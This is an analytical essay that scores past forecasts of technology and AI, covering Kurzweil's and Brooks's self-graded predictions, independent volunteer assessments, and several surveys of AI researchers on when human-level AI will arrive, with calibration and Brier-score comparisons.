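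The 45% figure is rough. The experts disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, and there is no baseline to compare it with because nobody in 1967 asked other experts for their own probabilities. Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser takes this denial to apply to the book's broad scenarios, which seems right, because a list of innovations "very likely" by 2000 is hard to read as anything but predictions.

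### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil is an inventor who developed a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech recognition. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next.

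Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions for 2009. He found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that he was still quoting to Fortune (2017). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he had said in January 2010 that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 102 were correct or essentially correct, which is 94%. Even the number of predictions in the same book therefore depends on who counts them and when.

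Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports nine volunteers' verdicts on them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order and marked them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. They made 531 judgements in all. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to judge. In 2020, another 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019.

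| Judge | Predictions | Correct or mostly correct | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

The remaining judgements were "partially correct" in Kurzweil's case and "cannot decide" in the volunteers'.

Late predictions explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' score. Kurzweil counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a couple of years. He defended this by citing his bet with Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, he argued, he would lose the money but his vision would still be right. Removing the "essentially correct" predictions lowers his score only to 78%. The volunteers were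 also lenient about dates, because Armstrong's instructions allowed every prediction until 2011 to come true.

Most of the gap seems to come from how each side interpreted the predictions. Volunteers had instructions to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a prediction, and whether that reader could have profited from it. Ambiguous predictions got no benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil tended to accept a prediction if some defensible reading of it fitted the facts. For example, he marked "Cables are disappearing" as correct, arguing that he hadn't said they would already be gone.

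They sometimes disagreed about the facts too. Kurzweil maintained that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, but IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. The volunteers could also have been wrong about some technologies. One of Armstrong's readers proposed showing them Kurzweil's arguments to see how many verdicts changed, which would have been a good test.

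How the text is split into statements can also raise or lower the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is false as a single prediction, but splitting it in two gives one miss and one trivial success, and the volunteers had instructions not to penalise predictions for being trivial.

None of these scores is definitive. Only nine of the 18 people who first offered to help Armstrong did so, and his two groups differed by 12 percentage points on the same book. The blogger Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% accurate, but he used a different list and was the only judge, so his result doesn't refute the 42%. Armstrong considers even 30% much better than chance, because a specific prediction can fail in many ways, though nobody knows what score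 chance would produce. One of his readers suggested asking non-experts to say in advance which of Kurzweil's next predictions they believed, and comparing the results ten years later.

The predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, and the volunteers marked about half of them plainly false. They unanimously rejected five, all about virtual reality or realistic remote presence, such as a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. They were most impressed by a prediction that poverty would still be a problem and one that people would use strong encryption while databases recorded their every move.

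Some predictions that missed their date may still come true. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* includes the prediction that people would begin to have relationships with automated companions and teachers, which describes 2026 quite well. The 2019 list should score well in 2029 if Kurzweil is about ten years early, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he thinks. The score will probably rise in any case, because most of these predictions stay true once they have come true.

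### A dozen computers on the body

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by "body LANs", or local area networks. Kurzweil rated this essentially correct. His example was someone sitting at a desk, with a phone, a camera, an iPod or a wireless headset in their pockets and a computer and a printer in front of them. The count depends on two of the definitions:

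| What counts as a computer | What counts as "on and around" | Number in Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|---|
| Something its owner would call a computer | Carried or worn | None, or one if the phone counts |
| Any device with a processor | Carried or worn | Up to four |
| Any device with a processor | Includes the desk | About six |
| Every processor, and every core within it | Includes the desk | Close to a dozen |

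Only the last row comes close to the prediction. That row would have surprised most readers in 1999, who would hardly have counted a printer as being on or around their bodies. The word "typically" also counts against the prediction, since many people in 2009 didn't work at a desk like this. The network is another problem, because although the headset connected to the phone, the camera and the iPod usually connected to nothing until their owner plugged them in. A manufacturer who had invested in body networks in 1999 would have been disappointed ten years later, so under Armstrong's instructions the prediction is false.

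Kurzweil sometimes graded his predictions generously even when their wording left little room for interpretation. He had predicted that people would create the majority of text by dictating it to a computer. In 2010 he acknowledged that most text was not dictated, but still rated the prediction "partially correct".

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He published his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, largely because he thought other people's predictions were too optimistic. Brooks (2019) explains that each has a date marked "NET" (no earlier than), "BY", or both, or the label "NIML" (not in my lifetime), meaning not before 2050. He has reviewed them every January since and intends to continue until 2050. The date 5,000 days after publication is 10 September 2031, and about 3,260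 of those days had passed by early December 2026.

In the summer of 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, ruled on seven more dates between 2026 and 2028, some of them 18 months early, which left 19 predictions open. These are the main ones about AI, robots and cars that can be judged so far:

| Prediction | Date | Situation in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models took this place in 2023 | Right about the timing, doubtful on the wording |
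| A conversational agent with long-term context is deployed | 2025 | Chatbots with memory are in wide use | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Far off | Almost certainly right |
| A driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Waymo's service is close to this | Too pessimistic, unless remote help disqualifies it |
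| A city closes an area to human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city has serious plans | First date right, second in danger |
| A laboratory robot can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | No demonstration | Right |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one | Almost certainly right |
| A robot carries parcels from the van to inside the front door | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Almost certainly right |

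This is a good record, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, since someone who believed that nothing would ever change would also get them all right. Across Brooks's tables on cars and AI, only six of the 32 entries include a "by" date, and one of those was for academic criticism of deep learning that, by his own account, had already started. Brooks anticipated this problem, and in 2019 he planned a separate colour for events that arrived much later than his "no earlier than" date or not at all, to mark that he had been too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that overall he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

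Brooks's prediction about the next big thing is more interesting because it could have failed in either direction. He had said that researchers would already be working on it and had published papers about it. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had appeared in June 2017. Asking himself whether he saw language models coming, Brooks answers "No and yes", because he expected something by then but had no idea what it would be. The phrase "beyond deep learning" makes the prediction hard to judge. Language models are deep neural networks, so a strict judge would say that the next big thing turned out to be more deep learning, and that the prediction still has until 2027 to come true.

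### Who should be the judge

Brooks grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but with a safeguard that Kurzweil lacked. In each January review, he copies the original tables with the predictions and dates unchanged, and puts his later comments in a separate column. Readers can therefore check whether he has made a prediction easier to fulfil.

The 2019 review lists the first limited driverless taxi service as coming no earlier than 2022, but the table Brooks published in the summer of 2026 lists it as no earlier than 2021. This looks like a copying error that an outside record-keeper might have caught.

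A prediction's meaning can also be unclear even when its wording is fixed. In 2019 Brooks wrote that a driverless service must have no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but its staff can look through the cameras and tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way. The cars relied on this help in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled thousands of traffic lights. They sent so many requests for confirmation that replies fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

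In 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the prediction about 50 cities and agreed to count services like Waymo's. This was fair-minded, since it made his prediction easier to refute, but it was unlikely to change the verdict because Waymo was only trying to reach ten cities. The same concession would count heavily against his prediction dated 2032, because he writes that today's driverless taxis feel like Uber or Lyft, which was his standard for that prediction in 2018. He has created a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something seems to have arrived early but falls short of what companies promised, and he gives Waymo as an example. The category is reasonable, but it also makes it easy for a sceptic to avoid admitting a mistake, as Kurzweil's "essentially correct" does for an enthusiast.

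An outside panel would be better if it had the definitions from the start and didn't know whose predictions it was judging. It still couldn't correct for the forecaster's choice of questions. Brooks nearly included a prediction that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject. That was sensible, but forecasters' scores can't be compared directly when each of them chooses their own subjects.

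Brooks's newest predictions will be harder to judge than his 2018 list, which could be checked by whether particular things had happened. In 2025 he made five predictions about the following decade. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

### The enthusiast's errors and the sceptic's

Kurzweil and Brooks both predicted when self-driving cars would arrive, so their forecasts can be compared directly. Kurzweil told Fortune that his prediction of them for 2009 hadn't come true. If they arrived in 2025, when Waymo was serving five major cities, he allowed ten years for something that took about 26. Brooks allowed at least 14 years for a service that lets passengers choose their pick-up points, and it took about seven. Under Brooks's original definition, truly driverless taxis still haven't arrived, so his prediction hasn't been proved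 wrong and Kurzweil's error is still growing.

Kurzweil's errors are nearly all in the same direction, and Luu gives an example of how they arise. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year within ten years. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not accelerating. Kurzweil had rounded the trend up and then assumed it would grow the way computing power does.

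Kurzweil's errors also varied by field. In 2020 one of Armstrong's readers observed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation had become good enough for ordinary conversation, roughly a decade late, while there was still no sign of carbon nanotube chips.

Brooks expects research, hype, deployment and economic change to move at different speeds, which probably explains why he predicted the spread of robots and taxis so well. When he was wrong about physical machines, he too was often over-optimistic. For instance, he expected governments to fund research into robots for elderly care, and they did not.

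Brooks's largest error is harder to see in the scores, because his list had no predictions about when AI would write software or prove theorems, the areas where it had advanced furthest by 2026. Many of his predictions were about getting machines through doors and traffic, and in 2019 he told a reader that the excitement about AI playing games meant "diddly-squat" for progress in AI.

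## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2013

Kahn, Kurzweil and Brooks could each stick to subjects they felt sure about, but people who answer a survey have to respond to the questions they are given. Since 2009, the organisers have usually asked them for probabilities as well as dates. For several surveys about human-level AI, including the four in the table below, the 5,000 days have ended or are about to end. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of British and American computer scientists. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, similarly questioned participants at a conference in Oxford, and Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*,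 polled four groups in 2012 and 2013.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | End of the 5,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | A computer with adult human intelligence | No probabilities; median guess 2022 | Between September 1985 and September 1986 |
| AGI-09, March 2009 | 21 | AI passes a Turing test | 2020, 2040, 2075 | November 2022 |
| Oxford, January 2011 | 35 | AI can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028, 2050, 2150 | 24 September 2024 |
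| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | AI can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022, 2040, 2075 | Between July 2026 and February 2027 |

### The poll of 1972

Michie's respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom list five figures from his graph as percentages, but these add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10 years, 17 people chose 20 years, 19 people chose 50 years, and 25 people chose more than 50 years.

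The median prediction was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Only one of the 62 predictions was clearly wrong after 5,000 days, but 18 were by 1992. By the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, no machine had the abilities of an adult, so 37 were clearly wrong. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet failed, despite early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. That share has since fallen to 40%.

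The median may still turn out to be fairly close, since it will have been off by at most ten years in 50 if human-level AI arrives by 2032. Some of that accuracy would be luck, because the graph has no point between 20 and 50 years, and anyone who expected a wait of 35 presumably had to round. Very little is known about how the poll worked. *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, notes that it is unclear whether Michie even ran it. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such forecasts and that one could only collect opinions.

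### The AGI-09 milestones

The AGI-09 survey is easier to test because it asked about several milestones. Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, six of them PhD students, and all but four were doing AI research. In the table, "2020" means the end of 2020, and the implied chance for the end of 2022, just after the window closed, comes from a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates.

| Milestone | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Implied chance by the end of 2022 | Situation in December 2026 |
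|---|---|---|---|
| Solves problems as well as a third-grade pupil | 2020, 2030, 2075 | 18% | Met, if school tests are the standard |
| Passes a Turing test | 2020, 2040, 2075 | 14% | Met for five minutes, not settled for an hour |
| Does Nobel-quality science | 2020, 2045, 2100 | 13% | Met, if mathematics counts |

In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023. AI therefore met the third-grade milestone, at least nominally, well before the median date of 2030. One respondent had warned that better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as the eight- and nine-year-olds who take it.

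The best evidence on the Turing test comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published in 2025. Judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of character, and 36% of the time without that instruction. This result supports the view of several AGI-09 respondents that the hard part would be faking human quirks and hiding superior abilities.

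According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the organisers told respondents who asked to think of a one-hour test rather than a five-minute one, because chatbots might be able to game the shorter test.

The evidence on Nobel-quality work is only weeks old. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but few people would deny that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is work of that standard. One could still object that a mathematician guided the early stages, or that "scientific work" means discoveries about nature. If the proof counts, the milestone came 19 years before the median date. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, the Slashdot contributor destinyland counted seven respondents who had expected the milestone within 20 years, and their forecasts now look the most accurate.

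On the lenient readings, all three milestones came early and in the order of the median forecasts, but together they are weak evidence because the same technology produced them all. Respondents were worse at predicting what would bring AI about. Most thought an extra $100 billion would make only a few years' difference, and several thought it would slow progress because scholars would turn from research to administration and making money. Since then, companies have spent several hundred billion dollars a year on AI, and progress has been much faster than the median respondent expected.

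### Oxford in 2011

The 35 people who answered in Oxford were about 41% of those at the conference. The 5,000-day window for their forecasts closed the day after Altman published his "few thousand days" forecast. Their median date for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2028, so the typical respondent gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within the window, and it did not arrive. That forecast has a Brier score below 0.01, but always predicting no change would also score below 0.01.

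Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for the probability that IBM's computer Watson would beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, with a range from 30% to 90%. Watson won, so the median's Brier score is 0.13. That score is for a one-month forecast, which is very different from a forecast over 40 years.

They also asked respondents for a milestone that would show human-level AI was at most five years away. More than half of the 24 answers involved an animal (such as a mouse, a rat, a dog or a monkey), a young child or a computer copy of a brain. AI has not developed in the order these answers imply, since it could prove theorems before it could find its way around an unfamiliar house. One respondent suggested "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". If Claude's proof meets that standard, this answer implies human-level AI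 by November 2031.

### A 19% chance by the end of 2026

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and got 170 replies. They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than in the surveys that began in 2016. Respondents estimated the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science.

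The median dates were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The end of 2026 falls between the first two, so a straight line gives

10% + 40% × (2026 − 2022)/(2040 − 2022) ≈ 19%

Assuming a constant yearly chance between those two dates gives 21%, so the method hardly matters. The 90% date affects only the later part of the curve, where the probability rises by 1.1 percentage points a year instead of 2.2. The same calculation for each group gives:

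| Group | Replies | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Implied chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 15% |
| AGI conferences, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 19% |
| Greek Association for AI, April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors, May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 13% |

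The windows for the two conference groups closed in the summer of 2026, and the other two will close between now and February. HLMI has not arrived. AI can do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, but not that of nurses, cooks or electricians. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most professions" meant most of the professions that exist or the ones that most people work in, though both meanings include a lot of physical work.

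If HLMI is still missing at the end of the year, 19% will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.036. But neither outcome would separate it clearly from a cautious rival who gave 10% or a bold one who gave 40%:

| Outcome by the end of 2026 | 19% against the cautious rival's 10% | 19% against the bold rival's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No HLMI | Favours the rival, 1.1 to 1 | Favours the survey, 1.35 to 1 |
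| HLMI | Favours the survey, 1.9 to 1 | Favours the rival, 2.1 to 1 |

If HLMI had arrived, the survey's 19% forecast would have received a very poor Brier score of 0.66, but events with a 19% chance happen about one time in five. Someone who had dismissed the idea and given it 1% would have done much worse, since the evidence would have favoured the survey's forecast over theirs by 19 to 1.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and let them choose any number. Cognitive science came top with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The answer is clearer now, since those last three are the main ingredients of today's systems. None of the three got a majority, although neural networks had just begun to beat older methods at recognising images.

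### Always 20 years away

Sceptics joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this with 257 predictions made since 1950 and collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. Ninety-five of them included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

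Just over a third of the dates, 34 of the 95, fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. This range begins shortly after a 5,000-day window ends. A cynical explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes the predictor's work sound important but can't be proved wrong during their career.

People might make similar predictions in the same decade for good reasons, so a cluster does not prove that the date keeps receding. AI Impacts (2015) compared older and newer predictions in an edited version of the dataset and found that the expected wait had hardly changed over time, with a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait. This fits the joke, but most of the predictions came from a single 20-year period. The surveys fit it less well, with a median wait of 50 years in 1972, 31 in 2009, 39 in 2011 and about 27 in 2013.

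Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, with much the same spread of waiting times as the rest. They took this similarity as a bad sign for the newer predictions. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. Someone who said "20 years" in 2008 could still be right in 2028.

Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI. The law seems to be false, since it implies that older people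 would expect much shorter waits.

The study's most damaging finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were each counted as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

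AI Impacts sorted the predictors by field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though the last two groups had only six people each. This difference between groups removes the evidence that expertise made no difference, but it doesn't show that the experts were more accurate.

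Armstrong and Sotala's other reason for doubting experts still holds after the correction. People become good at predicting when they get quick feedback, and nobody gets quick feedback on a predicted date for human-level AI. People are also better at predicting "grind", meaning steady work, than insight. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They inferred from the hypothesis's age that nobody was about to prove it, and that prediction held for nearly 14 years.

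### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 depends heavily on one group. Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so without the AGI group the overall median would have been about 2048 to 2050, eight to ten years later.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons why AGI researchers are likely to be optimistic. People who think AGI is achievable are more likely to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also work on the problem most directly, so they may know more about it. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* makes a similar point about the Oxford respondents, who had chosen to attend a conference about AI's effects on the world.

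AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, drew a very different crowd. Most of the academics there did not work on AGI. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Less than three years later, the AGI-09 respondents gave a median of 2040 for the Turing test. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

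People who volunteer public predictions are another selected group. AI Impacts compared them with survey respondents from similar fields and found that the respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. The comparison is rough, and about half the surveys showed no clear difference.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics like him were missing from the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply. Three did, and all three gave earlier dates than their group's mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later, but 25 of the 28 still hadn't answered. Only 29 of the 100 most cited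 authors replied, so the median for the whole hundred could be almost any year, depending on what the other 71 would have said.

Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages, which also affects the results. Only seven people said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI, so including them would hardly change the date of 2040. But 28 people said there would never be a 90% chance. If "never" counts as the latest possible date, the median for all respondents is the year by which about 60% of those who gave a date expected a 90% chance, which could be well after 2075.

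The more optimistic groups were not necessarily less accurate. The AGI-09 respondents were probably among the most heavily selected for optimism, yet AI reached at least one of their milestones years before their median date.

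## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and its repeats

The surveys up to 2013 mostly sampled attendees of a particular conference. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a wider group for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied.

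The survey introduced the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task instead of most professions. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Individual forecasts varied widely. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years. Seniority and citations made no clear difference.

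The 5,000 days end between 10 January and 7 March 2030, depending on when each person answered. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 15% chance of HLMI by then, and about 12% by now. Because the chance of HLMI by now was so low, its absence is almost no evidence of whether the respondents were right.

The survey's other forecasts are much easier to test. They covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and at least 24 people considered each one. Some estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others estimated the chance that it would be feasible after 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues pointed out that many of the predicted dates would arrive within a decade, so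 people could then check how reliable the experts were.

### Levermore's scores

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore checked all 32 tasks. Because the definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work, he compared the results with what the experts had expected after five and a half years. He judged that AI had met 10 milestones, against about nine expected, and gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. He then tested how the score would change if the experts had given different dates:

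| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the experts' forecasts were fairly accurate about the overall pace of progress and slightly informative about which tasks AI would do first. The conclusion about pace is better supported than the one about order.

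His method exaggerates the differences between the rows, because he used each task's probability from the last forecast date that had passed. For example, the experts gave simple Python programming a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten. He counted this as 10% after five and a half years, although a straight line between the two dates gives 24%. He acknowledged that a better analysis would estimate the probability at the exact date. Using straight lines for all 32 tasks gives a score of 0.22 for the real forecasts, 0.23 for waits 1.5 times longer and 0.25 for waits 1.5 times shorter. The experts' own dates still score best, but only slightly better than the later ones.

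The shuffled score also came from a single random draw, which did worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. A harder comparison is with a forecast that gives every task a 28% chance, which also adds up to nine successes. That forecast would have scored 0.22, about the same as the experts. The experts did have some idea of the order, since four of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance had happened, compared with six of the other 24. But these are too few tasks to show much skill.

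Levermore warned that his verdicts were somewhat subjective, and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met. Changing one verdict from unmet to met, on a task whose probability he counted as 10%, would have raised the Brier score by 0.025. That is almost as much as the gap in scores between the real forecasts and those with waits 1.2 times shorter.

He also had to judge what laboratories *could* do from what they had publicly done. A company may keep a result secret, or never attempt a task it could easily finish within a year, so his count of 10 is more likely to be too low than too high.

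### The milestones in December 2026

The median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks have now passed. The table below covers ten tasks, chosen because the evidence is relatively clear or because they show how the experts went wrong. Its dates are the medians in Levermore's table, counted from 2016.

| Task | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | What has happened | Compared with the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2017, 2019, 2021 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | On time |
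| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2018, 2020, 2022 | Still unmet in February 2023, according to Levermore | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, given a video of the screen | 2018, 2021, 2026 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but received data from the game instead of video | Late, on the exact wording |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2018, 2021, 2026 | Robots can fold clothes, but more slowly | Late |
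| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2018, 2023, 2031 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an advanced American history exam in 2023 | On time |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2019, 2026, 2036 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 | Five years early |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2021, 2026, 2036 | In April 2026 a robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human record | On time |
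| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2031, 2051, 2071 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best human score was 90 | About 25 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals, without help | 2026, 2066, 2106 | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but with some guidance and without choosing the problem | Partly met, 40 years early |
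| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2026, 2046, 2066 | No openly AI-written book has made the list | Not due |

The experts' forecasts for mathematics were much too late. Their dates imply only about a 6% chance that AI would match the best entrants by 2025 in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest whose problems are hard but have known solutions. Their forecasts were also too late for programming, and too early for laundry and some of the games. Levermore noticed this pattern in 2023, when AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and code but behind them in games and robotics. The gap in mathematics has since grown much larger.

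Robotics has not been uniformly slow. Robots ran a fixed course, which takes balance and powerful legs, almost exactly when the experts expected. Folding laundry requires handling soft cloth that lies differently each time, and the date by which the experts gave robots a 90% chance of doing it passed in 2026.

These 90% dates are a useful test of overconfidence. For nine of the 32 tasks, the 90% date fell by mid-2026. A calibrated group should miss about one of those nine, but this group seems to have missed at least three: Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry. If the tasks were independent, a calibrated group would miss three or more about one time in twenty.

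However, StarCraft is a doubtful failure. AlphaStar was already close in 2019, and a leading laboratory could perhaps succeed within a year if anyone still cared to try. If StarCraft counts as feasible, two misses out of nine are unremarkable, because a calibrated group would have more than a one-in-five chance of at least two misses. The bestseller is also a doubtful failure, because a publisher might refuse an AI-written novel, or readers might avoid it, even if it were good enough for the list. The lack of a success is therefore much weaker evidence about feasibility than a success would be.

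HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest tasks. The Putnam coming 25 years early is therefore not a reason to bring the HLMI date forward by 25 years, and the delay in laundry matters more. A forecaster interested in how soon AI could speed up scientific research would reasonably give more weight to the early result in mathematics.

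### Asking for a year or a probability

The survey asked about dates in two ways, and in 2016 the answers were inconsistent. People asked in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40. People asked for its probability within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%, where a consistent answer would have been 50%. For an AI-produced song good enough to reach the American Top 40, people asked for a year gave a 50% chance within ten years, while people asked about the ten-year mark gave 27.5%.

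Grace and colleagues found that asking for a probability generally led to later forecasts. The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. In Levermore's sample of ten, asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two.

The difference was still large in 2023. People who gave years put the 50% date for HLMI in 2040, 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it in 2057, 34 years away. A 5,000-day window starting with that survey ends about three years before the first date and about 20 years before the second, so the two answers give very different impressions of whether HLMI is likely within 5,000 days.

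The organisers assign people to one version at random, so the two groups should hold similar views. The organisers don't know which version is more accurate, and give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore partly a compromise between two ways of asking, and it may be a year that few respondents had in mind.

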